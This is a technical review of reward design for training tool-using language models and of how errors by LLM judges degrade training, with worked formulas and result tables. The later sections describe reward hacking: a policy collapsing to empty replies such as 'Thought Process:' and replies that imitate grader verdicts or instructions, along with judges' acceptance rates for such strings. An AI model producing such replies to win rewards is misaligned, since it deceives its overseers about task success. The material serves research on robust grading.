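Suppose the stored call books a restaurant table with three parameters: the restaurant, the time and a party of four. The call is worth five points, one for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and three for the values. If the policy books for two people instead of four, it earns four of the five points, and its reward is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 out of a possible 4. If it leaves out the party size, it loses a third of the point for parameter names as well as the point for the value, and its reward is 2.4. The formula therefore gives a higher reward for booking for the wrong number of people than for leaving the number out. In real use, leaving it out could easily be the better mistake, since a missing parameter often triggers an error that the policy can fix, while a wrong value goes through unnoticed.

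Qian and colleagues report a 17% improvement over the untrained models and 15% over models trained to copy examples, across several tests of tool use and question answering. They found that dividing the reward into finer parts made training more stable, and that rewarding longer reasoning could make the results worse. The drawback is that someone has to supply the right call at every step, and the policy loses points for a different call that would have worked equally well.

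At least one large training project has adopted this reward. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, describes scoring each turn with a yes-or-no format check plus partial credit for matching tool names and parameters. It attributes the idea to ToolRL. Most of the other papers here describe experiments on small models.

### Adding a judge's score for the reasoning

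Two attempts can make the same tool call, one for good reasons and one for bad, and a matching program gives them the same score. *AWPO* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a judge to tell them apart. Its outcome reward follows ToolRL, with one point for format and up to one for matching the stored call. The match is labeled an execution score, but the call is never run. The judge, a 235-billion-parameter model, compares the policy's reasoning with a reference explanation and picks one of six scores between 0 and 1.

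The obvious way to use this score is to add it:

R_mix = R_out + R_reasoning

For the restaurant booking with the wrong party size, R_out would be 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The judge's scale gives 0.75 to a good plan with minor parameter flaws, so R_mix would be 2.55.

Lin and colleagues expected the plain sum to cause trouble, because the judge and the matching program can favour different attempts. Instead they calculate each attempt's advantage twice, once from R_out and once from R_mix, and blend the two:

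A = d × [(1 − w) × A_out + w × A_mix]

The factor d gives more weight to tasks of middling difficulty. The weight w is calculated for each group from the standard deviations of R_out and R_mix. If these are 0.2 and 0.3, w is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. But w drops to 0 if the group already has the top outcome reward, or if this ratio reaches a limit that the developer sets. The limit is meant to keep a noisy judge's scores from dominating the reward.

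That limit can switch the judge off when every attempt in a group has the same outcome reward, even though Lin and colleagues say the judge should count most when the outcome reward doesn't distinguish between attempts. In such a group, the standard deviation of R_out is 0 and the ratio is almost exactly 1, which exceeds any limit noticeably below 1. The policy then learns nothing from the group. As a result, the judge has the most influence in groups where the outcome rewards differ a little.

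The blend nevertheless did better than the plain sum at all three model sizes. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.12% with the blend and 48.12% with the sum. The gaps were 2.38 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.12 for one of 1.7 billion. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.00%, so training on the plain sum barely improved it. Training it with GRPO on ToolRL's reward, with no judge, lowered its score to 41.62%. That result isn't fully comparable with the plain sum's, because the plain-sum version kept Lin and colleagues' other changes to the algorithm.

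Ma and colleagues address the credit assignment problem with a judge that scores each tool call instead of the reasoning. In their example, the policy must identify a French nobleman's paternal grandfather. It sensibly searches for the nobleman's father first, finds the name, and then submits the father as the answer. Because the answer is wrong, the reward discourages the useful search along with the mistake.

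To fix this, they had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, label whether each tool call in 10,000 attempts was necessary and whether it was well made. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict whether a call was both. While the tool-using model trains, each of its calls receives the smaller model's score, and its answer receives 1 or 0. With GRPO, the software normalizes the call scores for each turn separately and multiplies them by 0.01 before adding them to the signal from the answer.

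Compared with answer-only GRPO, this raised average accuracy on seven search datasets from 42.33% to 43.49% for a 3-billion-parameter policy and from 46.90% to 48.62% for a 7-billion-parameter policy. On mathematics with Python, the gains were 2.24 and 1.51 points. All four results improved, but the tables give no error ranges, and one or two points is a large gain from a signal a hundredth the size of the answer reward. Normalizing the scores for all turns together lowered accuracy from 42.47% to 41.18%, and the policy learned to make fewer calls instead of better ones. Having a model score whole attempts instead of single calls gave worse results than rewarding the answer alone.

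### The same four attempts under each design

The rewards have different scales, so their raw values are hard to compare. The table below treats the four attempts used earlier to illustrate Tool-R1's reward as one GRPO group. Each cell gives the reward, with the advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | Answer only | Weighted sum | Gate | Penalty | Separate rewards (answer; code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
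| Correct, all code runs | 1 (+1.00) | 1.60 (+1.20) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.21) | 1; 0.60 (+1.15) |
| Correct, 2 of 5 blocks run | 1 (+1.00) | 1.39 (+0.77) | 1 (+1.00) | 0.5 (+0.73) | 1; 0.39 (+0.90) |
| Wrong, all code runs | −1 (−1.00) | 0.60 (−0.88) | 0 (−1.00) | −1 (−0.73) | 0; 0.60 (−1.26) |
| Partly correct, no code parses | −1 (−1.00) | 0.50 (−1.09) | 0 (−1.00) | −1.5 (−1.21) | 0.5; 0 (−0.79) |

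The answer-only and penalty columns use ToRL's formulas, and the weighted sum is Tool-R1's. The gate column applies SMITH's rule to attempts at a task, whereas SMITH applies it to tests of a tool. It also assumes that one successful call is enough to pass the gate. If every block had to run successfully, the correct attempt with three failed blocks would earn 0. The last column normalizes Tool-R1's answer and code scores separately across the group, then adds them with coefficients of 1 and 0.3. SMITH's published formulas don't specify exactly where its coefficient enters, so this is one reasonable reading. The table omits ToolRL and AWPO because they need a stored correct call for each step.

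On these four attempts, the gate and the answer-only reward give identical advantages. They differ on a correct answer from memory with no working tool call, which isn't in the table. ToRL's rewards give that attempt full credit, with or without the penalty, and Tool-R1 gives it the maximum of 1.60 if the policy submits the answer in a single clean block, while the gate gives it zero. The gate is clearly right for a tool that other models will use, but it forces an unnecessary tool call when the policy can answer the question by itself.

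ToRL's penalty and Tool-R1's weighted sum give similar advantages here, never more than about 0.15 apart. ToRL's finding that the penalty didn't help is therefore more relevant to Tool-R1 than the two formulas would suggest. The methods differ more when only a little code fails. If nine of ten blocks in a correct attempt run and the last one crashes, Tool-R1 subtracts 0.03 from the reward and ToRL subtracts 0.5.

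Normalizing the rewards separately changes which of the two bad attempts the algorithm prefers. The weighted sum ranks the wrong answer with clean code above the partly correct one, and separate normalization reverses that order. In this group, the reversal disappears if the code's coefficient rises above 0.49. Separate normalization can also exaggerate small differences in code scores. Suppose seven of eight attempts have a code score of 0.60 and one has 0.54. In a weighted sum, that difference hardly matters next to the answers. Normalized separately, it becomes a gap of about three standard deviations, and with a coefficient of 0.3 it counts for seven or eight times as much as it would in the sum if half the answers were right.

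None of these papers compares a weighted sum, a gate and separate rewards by training the same policy on the same tasks under all three. Each paper compares variants of its own design, and the judges differ as well as the formulas, from Tool-R1's 3-billion-parameter grader to AWPO's 235-billion-parameter one. ToRL and ReTool don't use a language model to grade answers, so their results can't show how a code-execution reward term behaves when combined with a judge that makes mistakes.

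## How much does ordinary misgrading by the judge harm training?

A judge makes mistakes even when the policy isn't exploiting it. The harm to training depends on how often the judge is wrong and whether its errors are random. In code generation, policies have learned nearly as well with a fair amount of random error as without it, but in mathematics, similar error rates have eliminated most or all of the gain from training. None of the training experiments below involves multi-step tool use.

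### Error rates on ordinary answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two graders on answers to 500 competition problems from the MATH collection. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, produced the answers before any reinforcement learning. A rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An unnamed LLM judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. This matches the split that Gupta and Joshi found in their review.

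The judge didn't always correct the checker when it was too strict. On one problem, the reference answer was 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672, which is exactly the same number, but both the checker and the judge rejected it.

A single number, J, summarizes both kinds of error:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

J, also called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, whose verdicts therefore carry no information about correctness.

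Cai and colleagues report the judge's errors as 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, but these are shares of all 500 answers. A false-positive rate is the share of *wrong* answers that the judge accepts, so calculating it requires the number of wrong answers, which the paper doesn't give. The counts still set a limit. If C of the 500 answers were right, then

J = 1 − 81/C − 168/(500 − C)

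This expression is at most 0.035, when C is about 205, so the judge's verdicts on this set were close to worthless whatever the true number of right answers. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 52.0% on these problems. With 260 right answers, as that score implies, the judge's J would be −0.01 and the rule-based checker's would be 0.80.

The set may have been unusually hard to grade, because an untrained model writes some very odd responses. In one that the judge accepted, the model miscopied the sum and then printed an empty answer box over and over. (A later section covers judges that accept empty answers.) The judge might grade more orderly responses more accurately.

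Other published rates need the same care. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics training set in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Because that is a share of the rejected answers, a checker that rejects very little could have such a figure and still accept nearly every correct answer.

Not every judge leans towards accepting. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rechecks answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. When Cai and colleagues calibrated it on such answers, it accepted 93% of the correct ones and 3% of the wrong ones, a J of 0.90. That figure applies only to answers the checker has already rejected, which are the ones TinyV was built to judge.

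In the same paper, Cai and colleagues measured the effect of real judging errors by training each of four models twice on mathematics problems, once with the rule-based checker's verdicts as the reward and once with an LLM judge's. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based reward | LLM judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
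| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |

The judge's reward did worse every time, and it left the Llama model less accurate than before training. The other three models still improved, so this judge's J was presumably above zero, at least on the answers it graded during training. Cai and colleagues don't say whether the same judge graded the 500 answers.

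The result reversed with a different judge, CompassVerifier-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model built for checking answers. When Cai and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model directly on its verdicts, the model scored higher than with the rule-based reward on all six tests, by about one point on average. Tool-R1's judge has the same number of parameters but is a general-purpose assistant. A small judge therefore isn't necessarily a bad one, and its training for the job may matter more than its size.

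### Judges of agents

These figures come from short mathematical answers. Agents' answers are longer and looser, and fewer measurements exist for them. An August 2025 audit compared LLM judges with human graders on 925 agent trajectories. A judge of final answers agreed with the humans 65.30% of the time, and a judge of whether tool use was complete agreed 74.59% of the time.

Agreement alone doesn't determine J. If half of the final answers were right, 65.30% agreement would mean a J of about 0.31. If only a third were right, a judge that rejected every answer would agree with the humans about 67% of the time but have a J of 0. Either way, a judge with 65% agreement gives a much weaker signal than one with the artificial error rates used in most of the training experiments below.

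### How random errors shrink the signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze how J affects a policy trained with GRPO. Their argument relies on the assumption that the judge's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right.

Without normalization, a right answer earns 1 unless the judge rejects it, so its average reward is one minus the false-negative rate. A wrong answer earns 1 only if the judge accepts it, so its average reward is the false-positive rate. The difference between the two averages is J, which is 1 for a perfect judge.

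GRPO then converts rewards into advantages. Call the average advantage of an accepted answer U and that of a rejected answer V. With FN and FP as the two error rates, the averages are:

- right answers: (1 − FN) × U + FN × V
- wrong answers: FP × U + (1 − FP) × V

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(1 − FN − FP) × (U − V) = J × (U − V)

Training therefore separates right answers from wrong ones J times as far as it separates accepted answers from rejected ones. The rest of the training signal rewards whatever answers the judge accepted, whether or not they were right.

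Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.7. The policy answers a question correctly half the time and makes eight attempts. With a perfect judge, the average advantage of right answers is 1.86 higher than that of wrong answers. With this judge, right answers still have the higher average advantage, but the gap is 1.30, or 70% as large.

### Predictions for J above, at and below zero

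Rad and colleagues use this gap in an equation for the share of the policy's answers to a question that are wrong. The equation has three possible outcomes.

If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, however noisy the judge. If J is zero, the share has no tendency to rise or fall. For example, a judge that accepts 60% of both right and wrong answers gives the policy no information about correctness. If J is below zero, as when a judge accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the share of wrong answers rises towards 100%.

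Errors that leave J positive change the speed of learning but not its end point. Rad and colleagues estimate that at a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

That estimate is reasonable early in training but too optimistic later. If a judge's error rates are both 0.25 and the policy starts out wrong half the time, Rad and colleagues' equations imply that bringing wrong answers down to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect judge. Bringing them down to 1% takes nearly five times as long. The slowdown grows because of normalization. When the policy is almost always right, a perfect judge's rewards barely vary within a group, and dividing by that small spread magnifies the few remaining mistakes. A judge that still rejects a quarter of the right answers keeps the spread wide, so each real mistake counts for less.

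Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for two passes through the tasks and corrupted its rewards at various rates. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The theory also assumes that the policy is sometimes right, since even a perfect judge can't help with a question it never answers correctly.

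### Random errors in code generation

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a larger set of experiments. They trained models to write short Python programs for the 374 training problems of MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems). Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes. Every group contained 16 attempts. During training, the software changed some passes to failures and some failures to passes. Plesner and colleagues then scored the trained models on 90 other problems with the real tests, so the scores below are true rewards.

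In the main experiment, the software flipped either every result in a group or none. The table shows the scores of Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last two evaluations that all the runs shared.

| Share of groups flipped | Late score | Difference from the clean runs, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
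| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At misgrading rates up to 20%, the loss stayed within one point, but the intervals include losses of three or four points. The intervals cover only variation between training runs, not the added uncertainty from using a different set of 90 problems. A cautious conclusion is that losses were small at misgrading rates up to 30% and large from 40%.

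These results fit the theory. When both error rates equal the flip rate, J is one minus twice that rate: 0.6 at 20% flips, 0.4 at 30%, 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%. The policy learned well at a J of 0.4, less well at 0.2, and could learn nothing about correctness at 0.

Even at 50%, the reward still carried some information. An attempt with no code block received a penalty of −0.25, which the software never flipped, so the policy could still learn to produce code. The best scores in those runs averaged 0.599, above the untrained model's 0.487, before most of the runs collapsed. A reward like Tool-R1's has a similar component, since judging errors don't affect its parsing and execution scores. A policy with a useless judge could therefore keep improving its code while learning nothing about which answers are right.

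Two smaller checks gave similar results. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 250 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using a relative of GRPO. The best accuracy on 198 other questions was 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% of groups flipped and 60.3% with 30% flipped, compared with 54.0% before training. This is weak evidence, because each figure is the peak of a single run and training added only about six points. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Python problems. Its noisy runs ended well below their peaks, but its clean runs also fell, from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505, so the noisy runs' decline can't be attributed to the noise.

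### Why single errors cost more than flipped groups

A real judge misgrades scattered answers rather than grading a whole group backwards. Plesner and colleagues therefore compared four arrangements, all at a 10% error rate.

| What the software flips | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, last | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| Every result in a group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
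| One test, for every attempt in the group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| Every test of one attempt | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| One test of one attempt | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

For Qwen3 8B, errors on single attempts lowered the best score by 3.6 to 4.6 points, while group-wide errors lowered it by less than one point. GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, shows a similar gap in its best scores. Most of these results come from only one or two runs, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

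Flipping a whole group is a mild form of error because it exactly reverses every advantage, so the flipped groups only cancel some of the correct ones. In a group of eight with two right answers, each right answer normally gets an advantage of +1.73. If the software flips 10% of such groups, right answers get −1.73 in those groups and average +1.39 overall.

Single errors give a right answer in that group almost the same average push, +1.35, so the average can't explain the extra harm. A likelier explanation is groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. Flipping such a group leaves all the rewards equal, so GRPO learns nothing from it, but a single error makes them unequal. If the judge rejects one of 16 correct programs, that program gets an advantage of −3.87, and training pushes hard against a good solution. At a 10% error rate, more than 80% of such uniform groups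 contain at least one false verdict. These pushes cancel on average, but a training run is finite, and each push changes the policy when it should have stayed the same.

This matters for Tool-R1 and similar systems because the evidence for high tolerance of misgrading comes from group flips, while a real judge makes single errors. The harm from single errors is better documented at an error rate of 10% than at 20% or 30%.

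### Language models in place of the tests

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read the program and one or more tests and predicted, without running anything, whether the program would pass. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 achieved with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704. That policy peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from its judge kept rising.

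Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the small judge also accepted more incorrect ones. A judge that accepts most correct answers can therefore still provide poor rewards for training.

The small judge did more damage than 40% random group flips, which left a best score of about 0.82. This suggests that real errors do more harm than random ones of similar frequency, but it doesn't prove it. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and measured its errors on the programs of the policy it was training, so the two judges graded different work. As a policy gets worse, fewer of its programs are correct, so a larger share of the accepted ones will be wrong even if the judge hasn't changed. The records also don't show exactly how the software rewarded badly formatted attempts in these two runs. A rising reward with falling true quality looks like reward gaming,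 but Plesner and colleagues don't call it that because the two curves come from different problems.

### Larger losses in mathematics

Cai and colleagues found much less tolerance. They trained on mathematics problems with artificial errors, flipping the verdict on each answer separately. The table shows average accuracy on the same six tests when the algorithm makes no allowance for the errors. (They also propose corrections to the algorithm, which a later section covers.)

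| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 27.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 20.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 17.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 14.5% |

The clean score suggests this is the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 20.3% before training. If so, a J of 0.7 erased the entire benefit of training, and lower values left the model worse than it was before training. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts slower learning at these values, but not a decline.

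Small groups may account for part of the decline. Many competition problems are too hard for a model of this size, so all eight of its attempts are often wrong. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.10 accepts at least one of eight wrong answers 57% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.20 does so 83% of the time. Each such group trains the policy toward a wrong answer. Larger groups reduce the problem because a wrongly accepted answer is less likely to be the only one accepted. When Cai and colleagues raised the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 28.7% with noisy rewards but only from 33.5% to 35.2% with clean rewards, which still left a gap of 6.5 points.

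The 24.2% appears to come from the same model, group size and error rates as the 20.4% in the table, yet the two figures differ by almost four points. That gap between runs is larger than the error ranges in either table suggest.

Noisy training also damaged abilities unrelated to mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct dropped from 60.7% to 50.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 55.0% to 33.9% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With clean rewards, both scores rose slightly. This pattern is more consistent with false verdicts changing the policy at random than with them only slowing its learning.

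The contrast with Plesner and colleagues is still hard to interpret. Their 10% single errors reduced Qwen3 8B's gain from training by about a tenth, while Cai and colleagues' mildest setting reduced the gain by about two-fifths. The models, tasks and training lengths all differ. Plesner and colleagues also point out that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's published score on the MATH problems is 69.4%, whereas in Cai and colleagues' experiments it starts at about 48% and reaches about 70% after clean training. Much of what the model learned from the clean reward could therefore be how to present answers under that particular prompt, which it could already do under a different prompt. Plesner and colleagues caution that the two evaluations used different prompts and settings, so the mismatch doesn't show that either is wrong. The gain in their own experiment is similarly ambiguous, because their model's early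 attempts often ran out of space before finishing a program.

### Which kind of error costs more

J treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. Plesner and colleagues tried to test this with 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two errors. For each group of 16 attempts, the software randomly decided whether to turn every pass into a failure and, separately, whether to turn every failure into a pass. If it made only one of these changes, whichever one it was, all 16 attempts got the same reward and the model learned nothing from the group. Swapping the two error rates therefore left the training signal almost unchanged, and any resulting difference in scores was due to chance.

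The formula for the advantage gap gives a more useful answer. In J × (U − V), the second factor depends on how many answers the judge accepts overall, so two judges with the same J can teach at different speeds. Suppose one judge never rejects a right answer but accepts 30% of wrong ones, and another never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 30% of right ones. Both have a J of 0.7. For a group of eight attempts, the gap between right and wrong answers is:

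| Share of attempts that are right | Perfect judge | Accepts 30% of wrong answers | Rejects 30% of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1.69 |
| 90% | 2.33 | 1.69 | 1.33 |

False positives harm training more on hard questions, and false negatives harm it more on easy ones. A policy improving from 10% accuracy on a test like GAIA trains mostly on questions it usually gets wrong, and LLM judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, which is the more harmful error on those questions. Tool-R1's difficulty filter reduces the problem by discarding most of the questions that the policy nearly always fails.

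### Errors that follow a pattern

This reasoning assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. An LLM judge's errors also depend on wording, length, format and many other features, all of which a policy can learn to change.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects every wrong answer except one kind, which it always accepts. At the start of training, this kind makes up 5% of the wrong answers, so the false-positive rate is 5%, the false-negative rate is 10%, and J is 0.85. By the random-error theory, this is an excellent judge. But wrong answers of this kind are always rewarded, while right answers are rewarded only 90% of the time, so GRPO reinforces these wrong answers more strongly. As the policy produces more of them, the judge's measured false-positive rate rises. When half of the wrong answers are of this kind, J is 0.40. When all of them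 are, J is −0.10, which means the judge rewards wrong answers more often than right ones, even though the judge itself has not changed.

Random errors can't do this, because they give the policy no consistent mistake to exploit. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so an answer that earned an undeserved reward in one pass would usually fail in the next. They state that their experiments don't model a verifier with lasting blind spots.

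In one test, Cai and colleagues used grading errors that were partly systematic. The error rate depended on the answer's format, and a fixed calculation on the text decided each verdict, so the same answer always got the same grade. After training without correction for these errors, accuracy was 17.6%, below the untrained model's 20.3% but no worse than with moderate random errors. Most of the errors were still arbitrary, so a policy could learn to avoid formats that the grader often rejected, but no general writing habit would earn rewards for wrong answers.

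Tool-R1's judge is a fixed model, so any blind spots will last through both passes of training. Measuring the judge's error rate on the untrained policy's answers wouldn't reveal the danger they pose, because kinds of answers that the policy rarely gives hardly affect that rate.

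## What happens when a judge pays for empty, bogus or hedged answers?

Some judges accept replies that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed for this reason. By the end, the policy had stopped answering questions and usually wrote only "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of its replies correct. Other researchers have since seen similar collapses with different judges. Partial credit can also cause a subtler problem by letting a vague answer earn more reward than a definite one.

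### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 questions from a web-based collection. They used REINFORCE, an older relative of GRPO, with normalized rewards. The smaller model had no tools and wrote four attempts at each question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, about ten times larger, compared each attempt with the reference answer and returned yes or no.

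During the run, the replies abruptly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, too few for most worked solutions. The policy also drifted far from its original behaviour, despite a small penalty for drifting.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of cases it replied only "Thought Process:". Another 3% of its replies were a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. Altogether, more than 99% of the replies introduced a solution without giving one. The policy's true reward must have been close to zero, while the judge's reward was near its maximum.

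### How one accepted reply takes over

The collapse starts when the policy accidentally writes an empty reply. This can happen easily because many ordinary solutions begin with a phrase like "Thought process:", and the policy only has to stop there.

The judge then has to accept the reply. If the question is hard, the empty reply may be the only accepted attempt in its GRPO group, which gives it the largest possible advantage. Training then makes its few tokens more likely.

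The same empty reply also earns reward on every question where the judge accepts it, so rewards from thousands of questions all reinforce one short string. Correct solutions get less of this shared reinforcement because the numbers and steps in one are mostly useless for the next problem.

As empty replies become more common, they change how GRPO scores everything else. An attempt's average advantage depends on how often the judge accepts that kind of reply compared with the whole group:

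average advantage = (acceptance rate of this kind − acceptance rate of the group) / spread of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of empty replies and 20% of real attempts. The first rate is roughly the one in Zhao and colleagues' run, and the second is close to what *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured on hard mathematics problems. The table shows how the average advantages change as empty replies spread.

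| Share of attempts that are empty | Empty reply | Real attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | +1.35 | −0.19 |
| 4 in 8 | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| 7 in 8 | +0.22 | −1.57 |

Training at first mainly encourages empty replies, then later mainly discourages real attempts, although they are no worse than before. Once nearly every attempt is the same empty reply, the judge gives the whole group the same score, so every advantage is zero and nothing pushes the policy back towards solving problems.

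Zhao and colleagues didn't use GRPO, so the exact numbers in their run would have been different. Lyu and colleagues did use it, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, mathematics problems and several judges. On hard problems, an accepted reply earned an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, where the judge accepts most attempts anyway. In their runs, empty and bogus replies took over only on hard problems. However, they had fine-tuned the policies to produce such replies occasionally before training began. (The next section explains why, and whether a developer can predict which reply will spread.)

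One kind of reply usually crowds out the others, but another can later replace it. In three of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second bogus reply had replaced the first by the end of training. The judge accepted the second reply more often, so it could still score above average in groups made up mostly of the first.

### Which judges accept replies with no content

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was. They wrote ten replies with no content. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were phrases that normally introduce a solution, including the word "solution" in four languages. They submitted each reply as the answer to every question in five test sets, about 18,000 questions. Three sets contained mathematics, from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems, and two covered other subjects as well. Since none contained an answer,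 every acceptance was a false positive.

The table compares these results with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, which tests how well judges grade ordinary answers when given the reference answer. "Highest" is the highest acceptance rate for any single reply on any single test set.

| Judge | Average acceptance of empty replies | Highest | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
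| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge (trained to grade) | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier (trained to grade) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to grade) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |

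Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether a judge will accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B graded 94.3% of ordinary answers correctly but accepted two-thirds of the empty ones, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary answers would have had good reason to trust it.

Acceptance rates also differed widely between test sets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty replies on one set of general questions but 28.2% on the hardest mathematics set. GPT-4o, by contrast, accepted 21.5% on grade-school mathematics and 3.6% on the hardest set. Small changes in wording mattered too. On the grade-school problems, GPT-4o accepted the single word "Solution" 40.1% of the time but "The solution" only 7.6% of the time.

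These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones aren't uniformly safer. Lyu and colleagues tested two 2026 Qwen models as judges on 471 mathematics problems, using one string for each of 14 kinds of empty or bogus reply. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single opening brace on 84.7% of the problems, but no other string on more than 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5%. It may still accept a string that wasn't tested, since a judge can reject nearly everything and accept one particular symbol.

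### Why a judge would accept nothing

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves, find that their own solution matches the reference, and answer yes without properly checking the reply. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's instructions, leaving only the reply and the reference. The share of empty replies that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to 0% on grade-school problems and from 54.0% to 0% on the hardest problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general questions.

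That explanation can't cover every case. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B didn't see the question in Lyu and colleagues' test, and it still accepted the brace.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows another way a judge can reward an empty answer. In one example, the problem was a sum whose answer is 0.3, and the policy submitted only an opening brace. The judge, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, took the missing 0.3 from the reference answer and described the submission as a set containing that number. It then reasoned that a set with one number is equivalent to that number and marked the answer correct.

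Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B on 13 kinds of bogus reply. It accepted only 1.2% of them, compared with 66.8% in Zhao and colleagues' audit. The two tests used different replies, problems and judge instructions, and Huang and colleagues' instructions for general-purpose models left out the question. A published acceptance rate therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and a developer who changes the instructions would have to measure the rate again.

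An average acceptance rate for one kind of reply can also hide a serious weakness. In Huang and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of replies made of a random symbol. Lyu and colleagues gave the same model the same instructions, and it accepted an opening brace on 69% of problems. A policy in training could learn to avoid the symbols that the judge rejects and use the brace every time.

Some of the successful replies were empty. Others claimed that an answer was correct without giving one, or imitated a grader's verdict, an instruction to the grader or a message from the system running the judge. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, accepted 77.9% of the unsupported claims that came with a fake explanation.

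### Better at grading, easier to fool

Huang and colleagues also measured what happens during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without tools. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and a language model then rechecked the ones it had rejected, as TinyV does.

They fine-tuned one of their judges, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, on about 20,000 examples of its own grading, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned judge recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%. When it accepted an answer, it was right 73% of the time, up from 68%.

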